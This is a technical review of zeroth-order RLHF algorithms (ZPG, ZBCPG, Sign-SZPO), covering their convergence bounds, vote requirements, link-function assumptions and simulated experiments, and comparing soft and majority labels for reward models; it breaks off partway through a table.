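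The correct scaling factor for ZBCPG is $d/\mu$, as in the paper's pseudocode and proof, but one formula in the text has $d/(K\mu)$. Each parameter has a $K/d$ chance of being in the block, and its squared change is $1/K$ of the total, so the $K$ cancels. With the paper's block size of 20, using $d/(K\mu)$ would make every step 20 times too short.

### The convergence rate and the number of votes

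*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* had already proposed a zeroth-order method, ZO-RankSGD, that learns from rankings. Zhang and Ying point out that its analysis assumes error-free rankings of policies by their true value. Their own theorem allows for random trajectories and random votes. If $T$ is the number of updates, $H$ the number of steps in a trajectory, and $\theta_R$ the parameters at a randomly chosen update, then

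$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_R)\|^2 = O\left(\frac{Hd}{T} + d^2\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + \frac{Hd^{3/2}}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the expected squared length of the gradient, which is zero where no small change improves the policy. The $O$ notation leaves out constant factors, so the table gives the size of each term without them. The values are for the paper's main experiment, which had 100 parameters, 20 steps and $T = M = N = 1{,}000$.

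| Term | Source of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $Hd/T$ | Too few updates | 2 |
| $d^2\sqrt{(\log M)/M}$ | Too few votes on each pair | 831 |
| $Hd^{3/2}/\sqrt{N}$ | Too few pairs in each update | 632 |

These values add up to about 1,465. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the squared gradient cannot exceed 1,000 for a policy of this type with rewards between 0 and 20. The bound therefore gives no information about the experiment, even before the constants are included, but it is useful for showing how the errors scale.

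To find the total number of votes, set each term equal to a target ε and solve. This gives $T \sim Hd/\varepsilon$, $N \sim H^2d^3/\varepsilon^2$ and, up to a logarithm, $M \sim d^4/\varepsilon^2$. Multiplying them gives Zhang and Ying's bound:

$$TMN = O\left(\frac{d^8H^3}{\varepsilon^5}\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the bound by 256. Halving the length of the gradient divides ε by four and multiplies the bound by 1,024. For the 100-parameter policy and ε = 1, the bound is roughly $4\times10^{20}$ votes, but the experiment learned a good policy with $10^9$. For a language model with a billion parameters, $d^8$ alone is $10^{72}$. Because this is an upper bound, the number of votes needed in practice may be far lower, but the bound does not show that the method works at that scale.

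Researchers who use zeroth-order methods on language models need to avoid the dependence on $d$. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, assume that gradients are approximately sparse, which means that a small fraction of the parameters accounts for most of the gradient. In practice they perturb only the model's output layer. Their algorithm takes stored pairs of responses and checks whether a perturbation makes the preferred response more likely and the other one less likely, so each comparison requires computing time but no new votes.

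### Why the perturbation cannot be tiny

In ordinary zeroth-order optimization, a smaller perturbation is usually better because it makes the straight-line approximation more accurate. A common choice is $\mu \approx 1/\sqrt{dT}$, which is about 0.003 for the experiment's $d = 100$ parameters and $T = 1{,}000$ updates.

A small $\mu$ can make the gradient estimate inaccurate when the average gap is estimated from votes. If the average gap is wrong by $b$, the gradient estimate is wrong by $db/\mu$. The true difference between the two policies shrinks in proportion to $\mu$, but the error $b$ does not necessarily shrink, because it comes from the panel size and the curved inverse link function. At $\mu = 0.003$, the multiplier $d/\mu$ is about 32,000, so an error of 0.01 in the average gap becomes an error of about 316 in the gradient.

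Zhang and Ying therefore balance two errors. The curvature of $J$ contributes about $\mu^2d^2$ to the bound, and the votes contribute about $d^2\log M/(\mu^2M)$. The two are equal when

$$\mu^2 = \sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}$$

and both are then $d^2\sqrt{(\log M)/M}$, which is the vote term in the rate. Trajectory noise sets a similar minimum, of order $H/\sqrt{dN}$ for $\mu^2$, and leads to the last term. With the constants from the proof, 1,000 votes per pair give μ = 0.86 and a multiplier of about 116.

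The larger perturbation doesn't remove the problem by itself. In a standard proof with a tiny μ, vote errors add a term of order $\sqrt{T/M}$, which grows as training continues, so the panel would have to be much larger than the number of updates. Zhang and Ying avoid this by analyzing updates with large and small gradients separately. The progress from an update outweighs the vote error when the gradient is large, and the error adds little to the bound when the gradient is small because the two are multiplied together.

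The proof's bound is loose for votes in two ways. First, it bounds the bias of a reward gap by the typical size of its error, which falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$. Most of that error is random noise that averages out over the $N$ pairs, and away from unanimity the remaining log-odds bias falls as $1/M$. Second, the bound allows for errors that always push the update in the wrong direction. An error $b$ that is the same in every direction adds $(d/\mu)bv$ to the update, and since $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely, these additions cancel over many updates. They still perturb the policy at every step, so a tiny $\mu$ remains a bad idea, though more because of noise than bias.

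A developer with a fixed number of votes has to decide how many pairs to spread them over. Suppose the true gaps in a batch have a standard deviation of 1. Spreading a million votes over 1,000 pairs, with 1,000 votes each, gives a standard error of 0.032 for the average gap. Spreading them over 50,000 pairs, with twenty votes each, gives about 0.005. The second plan needs fifty times as many trajectories and has more log-odds bias (about 6% at a preference probability of 0.70), but half-vote smoothing removes most of that bias. When trajectories are cheap and votes are expensive, panels of a thousand are a poor use of money.

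### The constant that the rate leaves out

The rate as stated leaves out $L$, the steepest slope of the inverse link function between Δ and 1 − Δ. In the appendix, Zhang and Ying give it with $L$ included:

$$O\left(\frac{HLd}{T} + d^2L^2\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + \frac{HLd^{3/2}}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

They also use $L$ for a limit on how sharply $J$ curves, and treat the larger of the two as a constant. With the clip level that the theorem requires, $L$ grows roughly as $e^{H}$ under the Bradley-Terry model and is about $5\times10^8$ at $H = 20$. Bringing the vote term below 1 for a 100-parameter policy would take more than $10^{44}$ votes on every pair. Including $L$ when solving for $T$, $M$ and $N$ multiplies the total number of votes by $L^7$, or roughly $e^{7H}$. The abstract correctly describes the convergence rate as polynomial in the numbers of updates, trajectories and votes. But because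 the displayed rate includes $H$ and treats $L$ as a constant, the number of votes needed appears to grow only modestly with trajectory length, when under the Bradley-Terry model it grows exponentially.

The theorem's condition on panel size, $M = \Omega(H^2)$, has a similar problem. It requires at least some constant times $H^2$ votes, or on the order of 400 for 20 steps. In the proof, the condition is $M \ge 4(H/L)^2$, which any panel satisfies when $L$ is $5\times10^8$. The $L^2$ in the vote term is what makes many votes necessary.

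This problem also appears in theoretical work on other algorithms. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) is about removing an exponential dependence on the largest reward under the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some later work avoids this dependence by optimizing preference regret, which measures a policy's shortfall in preference probabilities instead of rewards. This helps because a preference probability cannot exceed 1, however large the reward gap.

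The exponential factor depends on how lopsided votes can get, and only indirectly on the number of steps. If the log-odds of one trajectory beating another never exceed 3, then rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 20 also stretches the link function, and $L$ is about 147. A linear link function that spans the whole range has $L = 2H$, so the complexity is polynomial in $H$.

The clip level of 0.001 in Zhang and Ying's experiment reduces $L$ to about 1,000, but capping large gaps can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the perturbed policy's trajectory wins by 10 in one pair out of ten and loses by 1 in the other nine. It is better by 0.10 on average. Capping the large win at 6.91 changes the average to −0.21, so the policy moves in the wrong direction even with an infinitely large panel. Policies that take risks for rare large rewards are most exposed to this.

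The guarantee also concerns only a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero but the policy may still be poor. For example, a policy might choose between two actions, worth 1 and 0, and pick the better one only 0.1% of the time. With the usual softmax parameters, the slope for each action's parameter has size $0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.001, so the policy is almost stationary even though it is almost as bad as possible. Zhang and Ying say that their result is only local. They expect convergence to the best policy under extra conditions, such as convexity, but call those conditions questionable in practice.

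### A billion simulated votes on a 5×5 grid

Zhang and Ying tested both algorithms in GridWorld, a simulated board of 25 squares. About half the squares carry a reward drawn from a standard normal distribution. An agent starts in the centre and takes 20 steps up, down, left or right. Each move has a 40% chance of being reversed, to imitate wind or turbulence. The policy has 100 parameters, one for each action on each square.

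Each training run made 1,000 updates to a policy small enough to write out on a page. Each update used 1,000 pairs of trajectories and 1,000 simulated votes on each pair, for a total of a billion votes per run. At Lambert's prices, those votes would cost at least $1 billion from people or up to $10 million from AI evaluators.

There were three baselines, all trained on vote shares. One trained a reward model and then a policy with PPO. Another was DPO with a fixed reference policy. The third was online DPO, which replaces the reference policy with the current one as training goes on. Votes followed either the Bradley-Terry model or a Weibull model:

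$$P(\text{perturbed preferred}) = 2^{-2^{-(r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{current}})}}$$

In the Weibull model, if one trajectory is better by 1, evaluators pick it 71% of the time when it comes from the perturbed policy and 75% of the time when it comes from the current policy. Zhang and Ying use this difference to represent people who recognise the better trajectory more easily when they see it first. Their algorithms used the correct Weibull link function, while the baselines still assumed Bradley-Terry.

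| Final average return | Bradley-Terry, 1,000 votes | Weibull, 1,000 votes | Weibull, 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 ± 0.09 | 2.13 ± 0.09 | 2.02 ± 0.08 |
| ZBCPG | 1.91 ± 0.09 | 1.90 ± 0.09 | 2.16 ± 0.09 |
| Reward model + PPO | 1.80 ± 0.09 | 1.72 ± 0.09 | 1.63 ± 0.09 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 ± 0.09 | 1.69 ± 0.09 | 1.69 ± 0.09 |
| DPO | −4.13 ± 0.09 | −4.25 ± 0.09 | −4.22 ± 0.10 |

The two zeroth-order algorithms have the highest averages in every column, but under Bradley-Terry votes their intervals overlap the reward-model baseline's. ZPG differs from that baseline by 0.14, which is barely more than evaluation noise could explain if the intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

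The intervals also don't measure how much the result would change if the whole training run were repeated, because they come from running policy evaluation 100,000 times. ZBCPG's average rose from 1.90 to 2.16 when its panel shrank to a tenth of the size. Fewer votes are unlikely to have helped, so the more plausible explanation is that training runs differ by more than the intervals show. In that case, a lead of 0.14 from one run is weak evidence of a better method. The leads under Weibull votes, mostly around 0.4 or 0.5, are more convincing, although the baselines had the wrong link function there.

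The reward-model baseline was also at a disadvantage because all its comparisons came from the randomly initialised policy, before policy training began. This practice had already produced odd behaviour in Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents. The paper describes the number of votes as equal across algorithms, but the baseline was also disadvantaged here, since its 500,000 pairs received half as many votes as ZPG's million.

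Zhang and Ying give two possible reasons for DPO's very poor score: its loss is valid only when actions have predictable results, and its penalty keeps the policy close to a bad reference policy. Online DPO has the same loss and differs almost only in its reference policy, yet it scored 1.71. The fixed reference policy therefore explains nearly all of DPO's failure, and unpredictable results can account for a few tenths of a point at most.

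Limited evidence suggests that panels smaller than $H^2 = 400$ can work. The smaller Weibull panel had 100 evaluators according to the text and results table, but 200 according to a figure caption. With that panel, both algorithms still finished ahead of the baselines. In a separate test of ZBCPG, Zhang and Ying split the parameters into blocks, trained the blocks in parallel and divided the 1,000 evaluators among them. With five blocks, each had 200 evaluators. Using more blocks sped up learning at first but produced a worse final policy, which they attribute to the larger bias from smaller panels.

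Returns also fluctuated more during training under both zeroth-order algorithms than under the baselines, and smaller panels increased the fluctuation. A run could therefore end with a noticeably worse policy if it stopped during a dip. Zhang and Ying suspect that a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy would make training more stable, but they did not test it. The penalty would need no extra votes, because a program can calculate it from the two policies' action probabilities and subtract the difference from the estimated gap.

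## Using only the majority vote

ZPG has to assume a link function because it turns every vote share into a reward gap before averaging. Nobody knows the true link function for human evaluators, and a wrong one can reverse an update no matter how many people vote. Sign Stochastic Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization (Sign-SZPO), a later algorithm by Zhang and Ying, uses votes only to decide which of two policies is better, so it needs no link function.

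### What a wrong link function does

If evaluators follow a steeper logistic curve than the assumed one, every estimated gap is too large by the same factor. This error is harmless because it changes only the length of the step. An error in the curve's shape is worse because it changes how much large gaps count relative to small ones.

Suppose evaluators follow the linear model with a slope of 1/4, but the training program uses the Bradley-Terry model. The perturbed policy wins one pair by 1.8 and loses three pairs by 0.7 each, so it is worse by 0.075 on average. With a very large panel, its vote shares are 0.95 for the win and 0.325 for each loss. The inverse logistic function converts these to estimated gaps of 2.94 and −0.73, which average to +0.19 over the four pairs. The policy therefore moves towards the worse version, and more votes would make this error more certain.

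Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, tested how DPO performs when the link function it assumes has the wrong shape. The simulated votes followed an equal mixture of two logistic curves, shifted by a distance $s$ in opposite directions. At $s = 0$ the mixture is an ordinary logistic curve, and as $s$ grows it flattens around zero. Over 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 preference pairs each, DPO did well at $s = 0$ and got steadily worse as $s$ rose to 1.5. A method that estimated the link function from the votes while training the policy did best throughout. Keeping only the sign is therefore the simplest way to handle an unknown link function, but not the only one.

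### One update of Sign-SZPO

Each update draws a random direction $v$ from a normal distribution and builds a perturbed policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$. The program then samples $N$ pairs of batches. Each pair has $D$ trajectories from the current policy and $D$ from the perturbed one, and an evaluator votes on which batch is better on average. If $o_n$ is 1 when the vote favours the perturbed policy and 0 otherwise, the update direction is

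$$\hat g = \text{sign}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(o_n - \tfrac12\right)\right]v$$

The parameters move by $\alpha \hat g$, a step along $v$ if the perturbed policy won the majority and against $v$ if it lost. A 20–0 win and an 11–9 win produce the same step.

Developers can also have a panel of evaluators vote on each pair. The update can then depend on whether they take the majority across all the votes or within each panel. In the earlier ZPG example, four panels of twenty gave the perturbed policy 14, 9, 20 and 7 votes. Pooling the votes gives the perturbed policy a majority of 50 to 30, so the policy moves towards it. Taking each panel's majority first gives two wins and two losses, so the policy doesn't move.

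### Why the sign is enough

Let $g$ be the gradient of the expected reward. For a small perturbation, the two policies differ in value by about $\mu\, g\cdot v$, so a correct majority vote gives the sign of $g \cdot v$.

Now split $v$ into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the gradient has a signed length $a$, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the sign of $g\cdot v$ is the sign of $a$. Multiplying $v$ by that sign turns $a$ into $|a|$, which is never negative and averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80. The perpendicular part is unrelated to the sign and still averages to zero. Therefore

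$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{sign}(g\cdot v)\,v\right] = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

The average update points exactly along the gradient, but its length is 0.80 whether the gradient is large or close to zero. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) had already used this property in general optimization, treating each comparison as a one-bit measurement of the gradient and recovering the gradient's direction without its length. *ComPO* (2025) applies such comparisons to language models and warns that the number of updates these methods need depends on the number of parameters.

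The alignment is exact only when averaged over many random directions. For the earlier gradient (2, −1) and perturbations in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), ZPG weights the directions by their slopes, 0.4 and 2.2, and recovers the true gradient. Sign-SZPO weights them equally, and their average, (0.7, 0.1), is about 35 degrees off. Sign-SZPO therefore needs more updates to cancel errors that it could have avoided by using the size of the gap.

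Wrong majorities shorten the average step. If the majority is right with probability $q$ in every direction, the length of that step falls from 0.80 to $0.80(2q-1)$, which is 0.16 at $q = 0.6$. If $q$ is below one half, the policy gets worse on average.

### How a panel sharpens a weak preference

If each evaluator prefers output A with probability $p$, a panel's majority prefers A with a probability that is further from one half. One more vote for A changes the result only when the other votes are tied. For an odd panel of $P$ independent evaluators, the slope of the majority's probability at $p = 0.5$ is therefore $P$ times the chance that the other $P - 1$ votes tie:

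$$P\binom{P-1}{(P-1)/2}\frac{1}{2^{P-1}}$$

| Votes in panel | Slope at p = 0.5 | Majority for A, p = 0.55 | Majority for A, p = 0.70 | Worth in single votes on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| 101 | 8.04 | 0.84 | over 0.999 | 64.6 |

The slope grows roughly as the square root of the panel size. *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes the result as a new link function for the whole panel, which approaches a step function as the panel grows.

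The last column is the square of the slope. Near an even split, a majority is as noisy as a single vote, so a nine-vote majority, whose signal is 2.46 times as strong, is worth about six single votes on different pairs. Nine votes on nine different pairs would be worth nine, and would also average out some of the luck in individual trajectories. When opinion is nearly even, a large panel's majority keeps about 64% of the information in its votes, which is a modest loss. Panels make sense mainly when producing a new pair costs more than collecting another vote.

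All of this assumes independent votes. Nine copies of a model that always agree give a slope of 1, exactly like a single copy.

### The convergence rate and evaluator sensitivity

With a suitable perturbation distance, Zhang and Ying bound the expected length of the gradient after $T$ updates by

$$\sqrt d\cdot\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon^*_D}\right)$$

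where $d$ and $H$ are again the numbers of parameters and steps, and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The last term, $\varepsilon^*_D$, is the smallest difference in value that evaluators can reliably detect from batches of $D$ trajectories.

The middle term comes from voting errors. With $N$ comparisons, the majority is dependable once the average preference probability is about $\sqrt{2/N}$ away from one half. For $N = 200$ this distance is 0.1, which means a probability of 0.60. Dividing the distance by $\sigma'(0)$, the slope of the link function at zero, gives the corresponding reward gap. Under Bradley-Terry the slope is 1/4, so the detectable gap for $N = 200$ is about 0.4.

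Zhang and Ying call $\sigma'(0)$ the expertise of the evaluators, but "sensitivity" is more precise, since it measures how readily they respond to a small difference. Doubling it helps as much as quadrupling the number of comparisons. In Kallus's experiment, the slope at zero falls from 1 to 0.01 as $s$ goes from 0 to 1.5. By this bound, Sign-SZPO would need about 10,000 times as many comparisons to compensate for that drop. Sign-SZPO can be run without knowing the link function, but its performance still depends heavily on that function.

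The bound requires far fewer votes than ZPG's, but much of the apparent saving comes from giving each evaluator an impossible task. For a policy with 100 parameters, 20 steps and a target gradient length of 1, it gives about 2,000 updates of 160,000 comparisons each under Bradley-Terry, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is $3\times10^8$ votes, against $8\times10^{19}$ for ZPG with its logarithm also ignored. However, the last term requires batches of about four million trajectories, and the evaluator has to judge which batch is better on average. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not aggregate large batches accurately and that a smaller $D$ is therefore preferable.

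### Policies that evaluators cannot tell apart

To define the limit $\varepsilon^*_D$, Zhang and Ying write $\varsigma(x) = \sigma(x) - \tfrac12$ for the amount by which a preference probability differs from one half. They require that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\varsigma(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)\right] \ge \tfrac12\,\varsigma\left(\frac{V_1 - V_0}{2}\right)$$

where $V_1$ and $V_0$ are the two policies' values, $V_1$ is the larger, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards in their batches. The limit is the smallest value difference above which this always holds. (The paper calls it the largest, but the condition only gets easier to satisfy as the difference grows.) They show that it shrinks at least as fast as $H/\sqrt D$, up to logarithms.

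The limit exists because the majority vote depends on how often a policy wins, while expected reward also depends on how much it wins by. In the earlier example, the perturbed policy wins by 10 one time in ten and loses by 1 otherwise, so it is better by 0.10 on average. If the current policy always earns the same reward, then under Bradley-Terry a single evaluator comparing one trajectory from each policy prefers the perturbed policy only 34% of the time, and a majority vote over many pairs almost always rejects it.

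Adding evaluators to each pair makes this worse. A very large panel identifies the better trajectory every time, so the perturbed policy wins 10% of the pairs instead of 34%. Larger batches help. With ten trajectories per batch, a single evaluator prefers the perturbed policy 51% of the time and a very large panel 65% of the time, provided the evaluators can judge the average of ten trajectories.

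This failure is more serious than the distortion from a wrong link function, at least for policies with rare large successes or failures. ZPG would estimate the +0.10 correctly if it had the right link function, a wide enough clipping range, and enough votes.

### What else disappears with the margin

Because a fixed step does not shrink as the policy approaches an optimum, Zhang and Ying reduce the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ counts the updates. Wang and colleagues instead ask another panel whether the updated policy is better than the old one, and reject the update if it isn't. After three rejections in a row, they halve both the learning rate and the perturbation distance. The extra votes recover some of the information about step length that the margins might have supplied.

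Noise also restores part of this information. When gaps are small, the average direction from single votes is about $2\sigma'(0)\mu g$, proportional to the gradient. Votes on a nearly flat slope are nearly random, so the steps mostly cancel, while votes on a steep slope agree more often, so the steps add up. A large panel removes this effect because its majority vote gets the sign right even when the gap is small.

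Margins could also help compare directions. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, study an optimizer that tests a point and its mirror image in each of many directions. Signs alone show whether to move forwards or backwards along each direction, while a ranking of all the points can also show which directions matter more. To find the gradient's direction to within $10^{-4}$ radians with 10,000 parameters, the optimizer needs on the order of $10^8$ evaluations using signs and about $2\times10^4$ using the ranking, ignoring constants and logarithms.

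The saving depends on the objective's curvature being nearly uniform across directions. Pan and colleagues prove that when curvature can be arbitrarily large relative to the gradient, rankings have no such advantage in the worst case. Their rankings are also free of errors, unlike votes, and policy training rarely needs such a precise direction for one update. Still, the idea suggests a compromise for vote data, which is to rank pairs by their vote margins without assuming how much larger one gap is than another. If evaluators are equally sensitive across pairs, an 18–2 result indicates a larger gap than an 11–9 result under any increasing link function.

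### ZPG with one vote

Zhang and Ying's ZPG already discards the margin when it receives one vote on one pair. The vote share is then 0 or 1, clipping moves it to Δ or 1 − Δ, and the logistic inverse gives

$$\hat g = \pm\frac{d}{\mu}\log\left(\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\right)v$$

The logarithm depends only on the clip level, so every step has the same size. Another symmetric link function would change only that size. Apart from the distribution of $v$, the update is Sign-SZPO's with a different learning rate, so it is equally immune to a wrong link function.

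With one vote on each of several pairs, ZPG counts each vote as the same constant, positive or negative, and takes the average. A 14–6 result over twenty pairs gives 0.4 times the constant, while Sign-SZPO takes a full step. ZPG's step therefore depends on the size of the lead in this case, and the assumed link function still affects only the scale.

With larger panels, a developer can also move gradually from log-odds to majority voting by raising the clip level Δ. For example, with 101 votes and Δ = 50/101, clipping turns every share into either 50/101 or 51/101. ZPG then uses a gap of −0.02 or +0.02 for every pair, depending only on which side has the majority.

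### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator in which a two-legged and a one-legged robot learn to move forwards. They ran 50 random seeds and used one pair of trajectories per update. The simulated evaluators followed either a logistic or a linear link function. They compared Sign-SZPO with ZPG, online DPO and a reward model with PPO, and report that it can compare favourably with baselines that assume Bradley-Terry. They used no human evaluators and present the experiments as a proof of concept.

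According to an appendix to *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, each pair received votes from 101 simulated evaluators. ZPG and DPO used the vote share, while Sign-SZPO used only the majority. Sign-SZPO therefore did better than ZPG with less information from the same votes. If ZPG had had only one vote per pair, the comparison would have been between two learning rates.

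The earlier version plausibly attributes ZPG's shortfall to an effective learning rate that varies uncontrollably over time. With 101 votes, a 51–50 result gives log-odds of 0.02 and a 100–1 result gives 4.61, so one step can be more than 200 times as long as another. Much of that variation is due to chance, because a single pair of trajectories gives a poor estimate of the average difference between two policies. The panel measures the gap between those two trajectories precisely, so if one robot happens to fall over, ZPG takes a long step. The experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales updates by their recent size. This cancels a constant factor such as $d/\mu$, but an unusually large update can still dominate the ones around it.

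This explanation does not depend on the link function. ZPG's link function has the right shape when the evaluators are logistic, so it cannot explain a gap there. With linear evaluators, the wrong link function and the uneven steps both hurt ZPG, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Running ZPG with a much higher clip level, or with more pairs per update, would show how much of the gap remains once the steps are more even. Without those tests, the result supports controlling step size more than it supports discarding margins.

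The theory does not cover this setting either. The convergence theorem applies the inverse of $\varsigma$ to $\sqrt{2/N}$. Because $\varsigma$ never exceeds one half, this expression is undefined for fewer than eight pairs per update, and the experiments used only one.

Wang and colleagues extended the method to several agents. Each agent perturbs its own share of the parameters and queries its own panel of 100 simulated evaluators, so five agents provide five signs per update instead of one. They started from policies already trained with PPO and repeated each run 20 times, keeping the total number of trajectories the same. The table gives the final returns.

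| Task | One agent, normal perturbations | One agent, ±1 perturbations | Five agents, ±1 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,375 ± 31 | 4,395 ± 28 | 4,399 ± 32 |
| Hopper | 2,558 ± 119 | 2,625 ± 79 | 2,658 ± 76 |
| Swimmer | 95 ± 5 | 91 ± 2 | 95 ± 2 |
| Walker2D | 2,376 ± 58 | 2,434 ± 55 | 2,649 ± 42 |

Changing each parameter by a fixed amount up or down works about as well as drawing the changes from a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of agents makes no difference, but on Walker2D five agents scored 215 higher than one, which looks too large to be noise. None of these runs used vote shares, so they don't show how using the margin would have affected the results.

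The best batch size depended on the task. On Hopper and Swimmer, single trajectories separated the current and perturbed policies well. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the two policies' returns overlapped heavily, and Wang and colleagues used batches of four. Their evaluators followed a linear link function with a slope of 0.01, so a batch that was 10 points better won 60% of individual votes and 97% of panel majorities. An even-sized panel can tie, and ties count for the current policy, so the perturbed batch wins only 46% of the time when the two are equally good. A panel of 101 would avoid this small flaw.

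## Training a reward model or preference loss on vote shares

ZPG and Sign-SZPO need new votes for every update. A reward model, or a policy trained with a preference loss such as DPO's, instead learns from stored votes by predicting the vote share. A unanimous panel no longer produces an infinite estimate immediately, but training can still push the estimate gradually toward infinity.

### The loss and its gradient

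Let $z = r_A - r_B$ be the reward gap that the model currently predicts, and let σ be the logistic function, so that $\sigma(z)$ is the predicted preference probability. For a pair with vote share $\hat p$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\hat p\,\log\sigma(z) - (1-\hat p)\log\left(1-\sigma(z)\right)$$

A target between 0 and 1 is a soft label. With a target of exactly 1, the second term vanishes and leaves the usual Bradley-Terry loss for a single winner. The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, and the derivative of $\log(1-\sigma(z))$ is $-\sigma(z)$, so

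$$\frac{d\ell}{dz} = -\hat p\,(1-\sigma(z)) + (1-\hat p)\,\sigma(z) = \sigma(z) - \hat p$$

Training widens the gap when the predicted probability is below the vote share and narrows it when the probability is above the vote share. Multiplying by the gradient of $z$ gives the change to the network's parameters.

Suppose one panel of five prefers A by 3–2 and another by 5–0. Majority labels record both as 1, while soft labels record them as 0.6 and 1. The table gives the derivative at three predicted gaps, where a negative number means training widens the gap in A's favour.

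| Predicted gap | 3–2, soft label | 5–0, soft label | Either pair, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 2.00 | +0.28 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

From a reward gap of zero, soft labels push the unanimous pair five times as hard as the split one. They let the split pair's gap settle at 0.41, the log-odds of its 0.6 vote share. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a network that can memorise the pair will keep widening the gap throughout training. The same happens to a unanimous pair under soft labels unless the developer clips or smooths its vote share.

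The derivative is at most 1 in absolute value, so one unanimous pair cannot dominate a batch as it can in ZPG. The derivative is also linear in the vote share, which is an unbiased estimate of the preference probability, so the gradient is unbiased even with one vote per pair. This reverses the earlier advice on smoothing, which does harm when the network already averages over similar pairs. Adding one vote to each side turns a single vote into a label of 0.67 or 0.33. Across many similar pairs with a preference probability of 0.9, those labels average 0.63, and a model that fits them jointly learns a gap of 0.55 instead of 2.20. Smoothing still helps when a network memorises individual pairs.

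### What majority labels do to the reward scale

Training on majority labels makes a reward model exaggerate preferences, even when it cannot memorise the training data. If 70% of evaluators prefer A, the majority of a nine-vote panel prefers A 90% of the time, so the model learns a reward gap of 2.2 instead of 0.85. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves that this inflation grows with the square root of the panel size in a linear model with normally distributed inputs. The model still learns the correct parameter direction, which determines which output scores higher.

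The inflation matters when training also penalises the policy for moving away from its reference policy. The optimal policy then depends on the reward $r$ and the penalty strength $\beta$ only through $r/\beta$, so making every reward 2.6 times as large has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 2.6. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error may correct for this without knowing it.

In image classification, too, training on majority labels mostly damaged the predicted probabilities and did little harm to the choice of top class. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained networks on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that several people labelled. The average loss against the human label distribution was 0.51 with soft labels and 0.73 with majority labels, but accuracy differed by only about one percentage point.

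Soft labels are not always the better target. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2025 study of models that grade each step of a mathematical solution, compared yes-or-no labels with soft labels equal to the fraction of eight attempted completions that succeeded. It found little difference on noisy data, but yes-or-no labels did substantially better after filtering. A step in a proof is either right or wrong, so a label of 0.75 on a correct step is an error, though the same label may be right for a question of taste.

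### Training on every vote separately

A developer can also skip aggregation and treat each vote as its own training example. If $o_j$ is 1 when evaluator $j$ prefers A and 0 otherwise, adding up the $M$ derivatives gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\sigma(z) - o_j\right) = M\left(\sigma(z) - \hat p\right)$$

which is $M$ times the soft-label derivative. For the 3–2 pair at a predicted gap of zero, three votes contribute −0.5 each and two contribute +0.5 each. They total −0.5, five times the −0.1 in the table.

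If every pair has the same number of votes, the factor $M$ only rescales the learning rate. If panel sizes differ, training on separate votes gives a pair with 100 votes twenty times the weight of a pair with five, while soft labels weight the pairs equally. The heavier weight is right when votes are independent, because the larger panel carries more information, but wrong when the 100 votes come from copies of one AI model.

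The equivalence also assumes that all the votes on a pair enter the same update. Spreading the votes over several updates leaves the expected gradient unchanged but adds noise. Using one randomly chosen vote at a time gives the derivative a variance of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.24 for a 3–2 split and zero for a unanimous one. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that this noise might help. With five labels per photograph, they got a loss of 0.56 when they drew one label at random for each pass through the data, compared with 0.59 for soft labels.

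That evidence is weak. Each setting had only five runs, and none of the twelve comparisons stays significant after correction for multiple testing. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes per photograph than with 25, by about as much as the claimed improvement. The networks made 200 passes through the data, so they had far more opportunity to memorise noisy vote shares than a language model has in one pass.

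### Many votes on few pairs, or one vote on many

The equivalence suggests that a vote is worth about the same wherever it goes, but that holds only if the model is right. Cheng and colleagues work out how the error in the learned direction shrinks with $n$ pairs and $M$ votes on each. Rewriting their rates for a fixed budget of $B = nM$ votes shows the cost of larger panels:

| Training labels | Variance with $n$ pairs | Variance with $B$ votes in total |
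|---|---|---|
| All votes, correct link function | $1/(nM)$ | $1/B$ |
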